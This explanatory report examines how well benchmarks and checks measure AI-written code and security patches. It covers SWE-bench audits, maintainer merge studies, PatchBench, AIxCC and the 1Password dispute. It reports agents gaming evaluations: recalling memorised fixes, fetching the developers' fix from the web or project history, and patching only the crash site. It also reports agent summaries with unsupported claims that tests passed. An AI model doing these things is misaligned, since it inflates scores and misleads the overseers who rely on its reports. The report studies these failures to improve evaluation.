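OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, mainly because its tests reject good patches and because models have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests load a function called "get_annotation". That name does not appear in the issue, so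 a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the 362 unaudited tasks have no such flaws, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference patch or details of the task text from memory for some tasks. This can help a model pass tests that are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly request, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

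At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that advice after a second audit. It describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. In one task, the instructions call for one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks were flawed mainly because their tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. AI agents reviewing the same tasks put this figure at 4.1%.

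Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A high score is weak evidence about a new model because the model may have memorised the fixes, and because the tests accept some wrong fixes and reject some correct ones. The patches that agents have submitted are still useful for studying what tests miss.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

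In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this question in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

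The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which patches were human. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Other maintainers had already merged all of these, so METR treated 68% as the most one could expect and divided every merge rate by it. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate would be 50%. In the main analysis, METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected without sending them for review.

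After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. The gap appeared in all three projects but was much larger for pytest (43 points after adjustment) than for scikit-learn (18).

METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is the acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. If we work back from METR's two averages, that range would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, so the gap is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

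#### Faults and matters of style

A maintainer can reject a patch that works. METR distinguished patches rejected for failing to resolve the issue or breaking other code from patches rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The finding that maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches includes both kinds of rejection, so it doesn't mean that half of the passing patches fail to fix the bug.

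The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without doing their main job. With Claude 4 Opus, the biggest change was that patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

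To see whether small objections explained the gap, METR also counted a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still about half their test-based scores, so small objections can't be the whole explanation.

#### Patches that the tests wrongly rejected

METR's method would be unfair to the models if maintainers would have merged many of the patches that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for it hardly changed the results. The sample was small and not random, so this finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which covered the tasks where strict tests were most likely to be the problem.

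#### How far the result applies

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the reviewers' complaints. The reviewers also lacked the automatic tests and style checks that projects normally run on a pull request, because these no longer worked on such old versions of the code. They knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the AI patches than a real one.

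The study gives little idea of how today's models would do. The newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. METR looked for a trend and found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference was only weakly significant. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error.

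### Requirements that the issue leaves out

Reviewers sometimes ask for substantive changes that aren't part of the issue. In one pull request to Pydantic, a library for checking data, a contributor added the requested feature by changing a format that other programs relied on. The feature worked, but a reviewer pointed out that this would break existing code and suggested adding an optional setting instead.

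He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned requirements of this kind into tests in *SWE-Gate*. They collected review comments from established Python projects, used AI models to select those that a program could check, and had an agent plant bugs in other projects where the same requirements would make sense. Each of the benchmark's 303 tasks, drawn from 75 projects, has one test for the bug and another for the requirement. Each task also has a patch that passes only the bug test and a patch that passes both. These show that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that it is possible to do both.

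In one task, the data-analysis library pandas should raise an error when it can't export a certain type of data. The first test checks that pandas raises the error, and the second checks that the message names the type. An agent that writes a vaguer message fixes the bug but gives users less help.

He and colleagues ran four models on all the tasks, once with the requirement written out and once without it. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model's patch passed.

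| Model | Not told: fixes the bug | Not told: also meets the requirement | Told: fixes the bug | Told: also meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 41.3 | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 38.0 | 66.7 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 36.3 | 61.7 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 4.3 |

In the paper's headline result, 221 of 644 working fixes (34%) violated the requirement in runs where the models had been told about it. In runs where the models had to guess the requirement, which are closer to an ordinary bug report, the rate was about 49%, judging by the paper's figures.

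Telling the models about the requirement helped them meet it, but they fixed the bug less often, possibly because the task had become more complicated. Each model had only one attempt per task, so part of this may be chance. The three stronger models did worst when a fix had to cover more cases than the one in the bug report, or had to release resources such as open files properly.

These rates probably overstate how often ordinary patches break such rules. He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could violate the requirement, which isn't the case for many real bugs. The bugs were also artificial. Still, even the best model violated an explicit instruction in 30% of its working fixes. A project that relies on tests should probably turn its standing requirements into tests too, since writing them into the instructions isn't enough.

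### Grading a patch as a maintainer would

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers divided their criteria into *blockers*, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores according to the criteria it meets. In one new check, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't show whether the patch fixed the bug. In another, it checks that the patch changes only what it needs to. When a correct solution uses different function names from the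 reference, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which would avoid the problem in the Pylint task.

One task asks for a function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero even though it did what users needed.

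Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at release, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores combine the share of patches without a blocker with a quality grade, so they are not merge rates. They are also out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version gives a zero to agents that look up the solution online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

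Cognition says that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. However, Cognition sells a product that competes on such benchmarks, and outsiders have little means of checking the claim because the company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

### Merges and reverts in practice

Maintainers of the .NET project merged about two thirds of the Copilot pull requests they had decided on. In METR's study, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the patches that had passed the tests, before any adjustment. The .NET rate may be higher because maintainers in everyday use can ask for changes, as they did with the Base64 patch, and can choose which tasks to give an agent. The models, projects and tasks also differed, so the comparison shows little about whether the agents have improved.

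The revert rates are even harder to interpret. Maintainers reverted only 3 of the agent's merged pull requests, so its true revert rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%, which could be above or below the 0.8% for other contributors. Many mistakes would also never lead to a revert. If SymPy had merged CodeStory's patch, nobody would have noticed the fault until someone tried an imaginary coordinate with simplification off. The developers would then probably have repaired the check and kept the rest of the patch.

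## How often do AI-written security patches remove the flaw?

A security flaw, or *vulnerability*, is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Benchmarks of AI-written security patches mostly use memory errors, in which a program written in C or C++ reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside. Developers find many of these errors by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. The input that causes the crash is called the *proof-of-concept input*. The crash report lists the functions that were running at the time, known as the *crash stack*.

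A patch can stop a crash without fixing the mistake that caused it, which may be in a part of the program that doesn't appear in the crash report. Running the same input again, the obvious way to check a patch, therefore isn't enough to show that the mistake is fixed.

### A check in the wrong place

mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, had a flaw of this kind in 2022, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *PatchBench*. mruby runs a program in two stages: a compiler translates it into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments (the values it passes to the function), the compiler puts each one in its own slot. With 15 or more, the compiler should pack them into a list and put the list in a single slot.

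In one type of assignment, the compiler's count leaves out two of the arguments, so it should start packing arguments into a list when the count reaches 13. One line of the compiler used 14. A call with 13 counted arguments therefore reached the virtual machine as 15 separate values. The virtual machine treated the first as the address of a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first value is a list. This stops the reported crash, but the virtual machine reads arguments in several other places without this check, so a similar assignment to an array still triggers the flaw. If the first argument happens to be a list, the check passes and mruby treats that list's contents as the full set of arguments. The program then gives a wrong answer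 without warning.

Agents often edit the crash site, even when developers fixed the flaw elsewhere. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 flaws that checks each patch only against the original input. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the crash stack, but Codex changed a function on the stack in 64% of those cases. Some of those patches may be fine, since a flaw can have more than one good fix.

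### Remembering or finding the published fix

The flaws in SEC-bench and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. To check for this, Shen and colleagues built a similarity score that compares the lines each patch adds and removes and the logic of the surrounding code, ignoring comments and message wording. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the developers' patch.

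When three models saw only the faulty code and wrote a patch without running anything, an average of 11% of their patches met that standard. When the same models worked as agents with access to the whole project, the average was 25%. In OpenEXR, a library for image files, Codex added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers did, with a slightly different error message.

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. But agents can also test their work, so they may more often arrive at the natural fix on their own. There are few ways to add a missing boundary check, for example. Shen and colleagues tested their score against human judgements of whether two patches were alike, which doesn't establish whether the model remembered a fix or worked it out independently.

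Agents tested on patching benchmarks can look up an existing fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetched the developers' fix from the web before writing its own. In another run, it searched the project's history for an earlier version of the same bug and copied the old fix almost line for line. A human developer would do the same, but a benchmark that gives the agent access to that history doesn't measure whether it can work out a fix itself.

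### Better checks

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, was an early attempt at a stricter check. It reruns the input that caused the original crash, then fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes. It then runs the AI-patched program and the developers' version on the same inputs and compares the values of their variables after the patched function finishes. In a trial on 113 simpler flaws, using models that are now very out of date, each model stopped the crash in about 60% of cases but passed all the checks in only 5–11%.

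Meta also tested the checker on 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing, only 5 of which security experts judged to be correct. The comparison of variables accepted all 5, along with 7 of the 39 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 18%. So 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong, which is consistent with the precision formula when the base rate is so low.

*PatchBench*, from September 2026, is a harder test with 213 tasks from 32 projects. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws that the developers had fixed outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find the right place from the crash report alone. To make memorised fixes less useful, they put each flaw back into the newest version of the project where the developers' fix could be applied in reverse. They then renamed variables, rearranged loops and made other changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, so that the old patch no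 longer fits.

They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, because published fixes can be wrong. One supposed fix for the graphics library Skia stopped the crash only by changing how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input.

A patch has to pass two groups of checks. In the first, two fuzzers each spend ten minutes looking for new crashing inputs. One explores variations close to the path of the original crash and typically finds 33 inputs per flaw. The other searches more widely and typically finds 4. The patch fails if any of these inputs causes a memory error in the patched program.

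The second group checks that the program still works. On harmless inputs, the patched program must not produce new memory errors, and its output must match that of the program with the reference patch. It must also pass every *unit test* (a test of one small part of a program) that the reference version passes. The output is not compared with the original program's because a correct patch sometimes has to change the output. In mruby, for example, the faulty compiler also produced wrong results for some inputs that did not cause a crash.

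On the new tasks, at most 1.4% of the patches from three agents counted as memorised. These tasks are also harder, so memory may not account for all the similarity on SEC-bench. About 40% of the patches scored zero, which means the agent edited an entirely different place from the reference patch.

### How many wrong patches pass the original input

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of the 11 agents. It passed the original input on 97.2% of the tasks and the full validation on 59.2%. On 38.0% of all tasks, its result passed the original input but was invalid. Its results were invalid on 40.8% of tasks in total, so the single-input check had a false acceptance rate of about 93% (38.0/40.8).

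The same calculation works for stricter combinations of checks:

| Checks on Codex's patches | Tasks passed | Share of invalid results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original crashing input | 97.2% | 93% |
| All crashing inputs | 81.7% | 55% |
| All crashing inputs, new memory errors and unit tests | 67.7% | 21% |
| All of these and the comparison of outputs | 59.2% | 0% |

The last figure is zero by definition, since a patch counts as valid if it passes the full validation. Shen and colleagues checked by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower the success rate to about 55%. They also checked whether the comparison of outputs rejects good patches. Eighteen Codex patches failed only that comparison, and none of them had fixed the flaw.

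A weaker agent can make the single-input check look much better. RoboDuck was one of the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems found and fixed flaws. Running GPT-5.6 Sol, RoboDuck passed the original input on 46.5% of tasks and the full validation on 29.6%. By the same calculation, the check accepted only 24% of its invalid results. But RoboDuck often stopped without producing a patch. *PatchBench* counts these cases as failures, so they lower the 24% figure without showing that the check can detect a bad patch.

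The check accepted 52% of the invalid results from Buttercup, another of the top three. That figure rises to about 88% after excluding the 23.5% of tasks on which Buttercup produced no patch because it could not find the relevant code.

Scores based only on the original input also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5, running in the open-source agent OpenHands, passed the original input on 96.2% of tasks, compared with 77.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same agent. Gemini was slightly ahead on the full validation, at 44.1% to GPT-5's 42.3%.

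#### When the agent has the crashing input

The 93% is high partly because the agents had the original input and could run it any number of times. An agent that tests its patch this way will rarely submit one that fails, so running the input again afterwards adds little evidence.

An experiment by Le and colleagues supports this explanation. They collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and scored patches with the tests developers had added alongside their own fixes. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 on the 62 Go bugs with and without a short program that triggers the flaw. Providing the program raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%, and the share that passed the developers' tests from 41.9% to 48.4%.

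Seeing the input that triggers the crash helped the model stop the crash much more than write a good patch. When the model had not seen this input, the crash check accepted about 47% of the results that failed the developers' tests, compared with 91% when it had. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It would still be sensible to keep at least one crashing input hidden from the agent.

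For 25 C and C++ bugs, the trigger made no difference to either rate. The trigger for these bugs was usually a data file that means little to a reader, and the bug report already included the crash stack.

#### Newer models

Le and colleagues also compared three models that had not seen the trigger:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
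| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

A third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash still failed the developers' tests. The projects' older tests were little help, since about 95% of the model's patches passed them.

One of the bugs was in PHP's "range" function, which makes a list of numbers between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was 9.9 and the other was an empty list. A patch that rejects any endpoint of the wrong type stops the crash, but it also rejects the text "0", which PHP is supposed to convert to a number. The developers' patch still accepts "0", and their new test checks that it does.

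Developers' tests can also be too strict, as the audits of SWE-bench showed. Le and colleagues found another problem in an earlier version of their own set-up. In one example, the agent correctly fixed a bug in a web framework and improved a test file that the developers had also changed. The changes conflicted, so the developers' test could not run and the patch counted as a failure. Such conflicts affected as many as 32% of cases in one run. The researchers now restore the test files before grading.

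### What the wrong patches do

About half of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed *PatchBench*'s validation had added an overly narrow check or similar guard near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where the program had overrun it, but the same bad values could still overflow other arrays later.

Other patches removed the flaw but broke something users need. Buttercup prevented a memory error in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. GenProg's patches used the same shortcut. In Assimp, which reads 3D models, Claude Code's rewrite of a faulty loop prevented the error but changed the number of faces in the resulting model.

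Spending more doesn't seem to solve these problems. When Shen and colleagues raised Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task, its success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

These rates probably understate how well the agents would do on ordinary flaws, since *PatchBench* leaves out every flaw that the developers fixed on the crash stack. But they may also be too high, because ten minutes of fuzzing can't cover every path through a program.

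### AIxCC patches that passed every automatic check

The AIxCC final used 63 flaws that experts had written into real C and Java projects for the contest, so there were no published fixes for a model to have memorized. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later gave the same flaws to Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the projects' tests, but reviewers judged 20 of them (38%) wrong. They also rejected 26 of 57 such patches (46%) from MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent.

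When a program got stuck in an endless loop, the agents often added an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions instead of correcting the loop. Another patch stopped an archive from writing files outside its folder, as intended, but also rewrote the archive's internal links, which it should only have checked.

Two of the more accurate systems in the contest got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The accurate systems generally tested their patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the program again after patching, or had a language model review the result. One team had no wrong patches, though Zhang and colleagues think this probably reflects strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched. Two other teams got fewer than a third of their patches right, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two flaws.

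Newer models fix more flaws, but not all of them. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with ten combinations of agent and model from early 2026. The team, which had competed in the contest and shares members with the earlier study, reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for the older Claude Code. About 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong.

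The most common mistake was changing the program's normal behaviour. For example, one patch correctly checked for a missing value but skipped the rest of the function. The reviewers disagreed about only 4 of the 145 patches they had classified as wrong. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, could not classify most of the SWE-bench patches they examined. Reviewers may find it easier to agree on whether a patch removes a security flaw than on whether it resolves a vague bug report.

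Team Atlanta's success rate is higher than the one in *PatchBench*, even though Team Atlanta used older models. The contest favoured variety over difficulty, and many of the flaws in it needed only a standard fix close to where the program crashed.

### The dispute over 1Password's FLAWED study

A study of more complex flaws reported much lower success. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* in August 2026 for the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious flaws that had become public between March and May, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux computer take control of it. The others were in Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, the AI toolkit Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI coding agent. Fixing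 each flaw required changes in several files, functions or paths through the code.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write 540 patches each for every flaw, varying the instructions and how freely the model could work. They discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the real fix, which left 6,080. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

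| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, for example, an attacker could send text that the program would run as code. The proper fix was to use a restricted component in place of the one that ran the text. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead, which blocked the known attack but left the dangerous component in place.

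The 26% average is less precise than the large number of patches makes it look, because there were only six flaws and the success rate varied a lot between them. A different six could have given a very different average.

#### Misleading instructions and limits on the agents

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a rebuttal titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's Open Source Security Foundation guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Trail of Bits pointed out that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, and some prohibited testing. An average over such prompts does not show what results a careful developer would get.

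1Password reports that 31% of patches were clean when the model was given only vetted, correct guidance, and 15% when the guidance was wrong. On these figures, misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low average. However, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post, cites 65.0% for correct guidance, a figure from the August paper. Both sources give 15% for wrong guidance, so they probably differ in which prompts they count as correct. If 65.0% is the fairer figure, a developer who understands the flaw could expect much better results than the headline suggests.

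Wheeler also repeats Trail of Bits' complaint that the study used only the default reasoning settings (medium for ChatGPT and high for Claude). Nobody has published a rerun at the highest settings, so their effect is unknown. *PatchBench* found little benefit from a bigger budget, but it kept the reasoning effort at medium.

Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, after excluding patches that seemed to have used the official fix. The 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of those patches that were correct. The actual share could be much lower, because the same kind of check accepted 93% of Codex's invalid results on *PatchBench*.

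#### Errors in the grading

The models graded their own patches and each other's, and 1Password averaged the two grades. As flyingpenguin notes, the paper reports that the automatic grade matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. There were five possible grades, so some disagreements may have been minor, but the agreement rate is still too low to justify quoting figures to a tenth of a percent.

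The known grading errors mostly made the models look better than they were. The study's reference fix for Copy Fail contained a small error that the Linux maintainers corrected in their next change. The same error appeared in 248 of the 783 patches for this flaw, and the graders caught it in only 24. For the Chrome flaw, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the error elsewhere instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

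The study did not measure how often human developers succeed on their first attempt. flyingpenguin argues that people might do badly too, citing the Linux maintainers' mistake and a fix by the freenginx web server's maintainers that let a client crash the program. Two faulty fixes are too few to establish a rate, but without a human baseline, the 26% doesn't show that AI patches are worse than human ones.

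#### Interests and revisions

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. 1Password sells security products and used the study to launch a research team. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests to 19 projects in the first week, and the 1Password paper criticises two of the project's patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that Trail of Bits was the previous employer of all the paper's authors. Hussain, also a former Trail of Bits employee, criticises the paper for claiming there was very little earlier research while failing to cite AutoPatchBench.

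1Password replies that it wanted to reproduce the constraints developers face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information about a flaw. It accepts that these choices may have held the agents back, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, so others can regrade them.

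The company updated the paper on 26 October, without Hoodlet's involvement. Yamashita (2026), writing about the study for the Japanese news site ITmedia, lists a new title for the paper that refers to "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities" instead of patches by frontier models in general. The new title more fairly describes what the researchers tested, but the article's headline still states that AI-generated patches are defective three times out of four.

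## How well do AI reviewers, generated tests and formal proofs catch bad fixes?

Researchers found most of the wrong patches described so far by comparing them with a reference patch or running tests that the agent had not seen. A maintainer who receives a fix for a new bug has neither. Apart from the project's existing tests, the automatic checks available are an AI reviewer, AI-written tests, and a formal proof that the program does what it should.

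### AI reviewers that see the correct fix

An AI reviewer reads a patch and predicts whether it works, usually without running the project's code. This avoids having to set up the project, but the reviewer can misread what the code does. In an example from Ugare and Chandra, two Django patches try to shorten a year such as 476 to its last two digits. One of them calls a function named "format". Claude Opus 4.5 assumed this was Python's built-in function, which would give the right answer, and predicted that both patches would get the same test results. But the Django file defines its own "format", which expects a date instead of a number, so that patch crashes.

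To discourage such guesses, the researchers had the model fill in a form before giving a verdict, writing down what each patch changes and tracing what every relevant test would do with each patch. With the form, the model looked up "format" and noticed the crash.

Two models then compared each of 200 patches by another AI agent with the developers' fix and predicted whether both would get the same test results. Half of the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

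| What the reviewer did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and the two patches | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Also read the full text of the changed files | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Explored the whole project | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Explored the project and filled in the form | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Letting Opus 4.5 explore the project made almost no difference to its accuracy unless it also had to fill in the form. On the 170 harder pairs, the form raised its accuracy from 78% to 89%, but the model took nearly three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from pairs that got the same results. When the results differed, the model missed the difference in 17% of pairs with the form and 21% without it. If a project used this reviewer to compare patches with a known fix, the main benefit of the form would be that the reviewer rejected fewer good patches.

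These figures don't measure how well the models would review a fix for a new bug. For each of the 200 patches, the models could read the developers' fix and the tests that came with it. They also only had to predict test results, so a wrong patch that passes the tests, such as CodeStory's change to SymPy, would count as correct.

### AI reviewers without a reference patch

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests a reviewer that doesn't need to see the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the issue, explores the project and writes a checklist for a good patch, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. The items cover whether the patch changes only what is necessary, meets the issue's requirements, avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and should run without errors. GPT-5 then marks each item met or not met, and the patch's score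 is the weighted share of items it meets.

The researchers had two small models write 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and compared ways of choosing one of the 16. The table gives the percentage of issues for which the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
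| Best result on tests by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Highest direct rating from GPT-5 | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Highest checklist score | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Choosing patches with the checklist closed about 60% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. The checklist also did better than the generated tests, partly because, according to the researchers, it is hard to write tests that run and can tell good patches from bad ones.

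Choosing the best of 16 patches is easier than deciding whether to accept one. In about 89% of random pairs, a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed. But for almost half of the issues, none of Qwen3-32B's 16 patches passed, and this method still submits the highest-scoring one, so a project would need a minimum score as well as a ranking.

The researchers tried a minimum score of 0.7 and looked at patches that passed the tests but scored lower. GPT-5 judged 54% of the reviewer's objections useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or a special case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for instance because the checklist required one way of fixing the bug. GPT-5 had also marked the checklists, so an independent judge might find fewer of the objections useful.

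An even smaller model can check whether an agent's account of its work matches the evidence, such as a claim that all tests passed. In a test in *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026), one such model flagged 788 of 1,014 reports that contained unsupported claims and 87 of 1,001 that did not.

### Judging a generated test

A generated test that fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference patch can still reject a different correct fix or accept a wrong one. *TestPrism* detects both kinds of error using ten labelled solutions per task.

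Tests from the best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, accepted 21% of the wrong solutions and rejected 27% of the correct alternatives. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were stricter, accepting 14% of the wrong solutions and rejecting 39% of the correct alternatives. If half of all candidate fixes were correct, about 78% of those that passed the Fable tests would be correct, but this share would fall to about 28% if only a tenth of candidates were correct.

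Li and colleagues also measured how much the verdict on a test depends on the solutions they run it on, using 50 tasks and averaging over the best agents from six model families. With only the reference solution, 49% of the sets of tests gave the right results. Adding five more correct solutions lowered the share to 38%, and adding five wrong ones instead lowered it to 30%. With a mix of nine extra correct and wrong solutions, it was 24%. Another five lowered it only to 23%, so ten solutions, including the reference, seem to expose most of the errors that a somewhat larger pool would.

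Two experts examined 286 of the failures. In half of them, the test ran the relevant code but checked the result badly. For example, tests for a program that splits text into groups of brackets included unmatched brackets but checked only the number of groups, so they accepted a program that threw away valid groups. In about a third, the tests left out an input that mattered. Tests for a poker program never compared the straight A-2-3-4-5 with three of a kind, so they accepted a program that didn't recognise that straight. In the remaining 15%, the test code itself was faulty.

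### Tests that agree with a wrong fix

A model that misunderstands a bug may write a wrong fix and then a test that expects the wrong behaviour. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among 832 bugs in Java projects. For each bug, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the faulty functions and the tests that had exposed it. Each model wrote a fix and then more tests, but could not run any code.

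The researchers ran every new test on the buggy program, the developers' fix and the model's own fix. They counted a test as valid if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fix. Only 48% of GPT-5's tests were valid, 35% of DeepSeek-R1's and 31% of Claude's. Many of the invalid tests never triggered the bug. For example, the faulty code in Mockito, a Java testing tool, mishandled comparisons of an object with itself, but Claude's test only compared objects with missing values, which already worked.

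Cai and colleagues then examined 269 of the tests by hand. Nine failed on the buggy program and passed on the model's fixes, but failed on the developers' fixes, so these tests contained the same mistakes as the model's fixes. Another 13 were valid but covered only part of the bug, and the model's fixes passed them although they failed the developers' tests.

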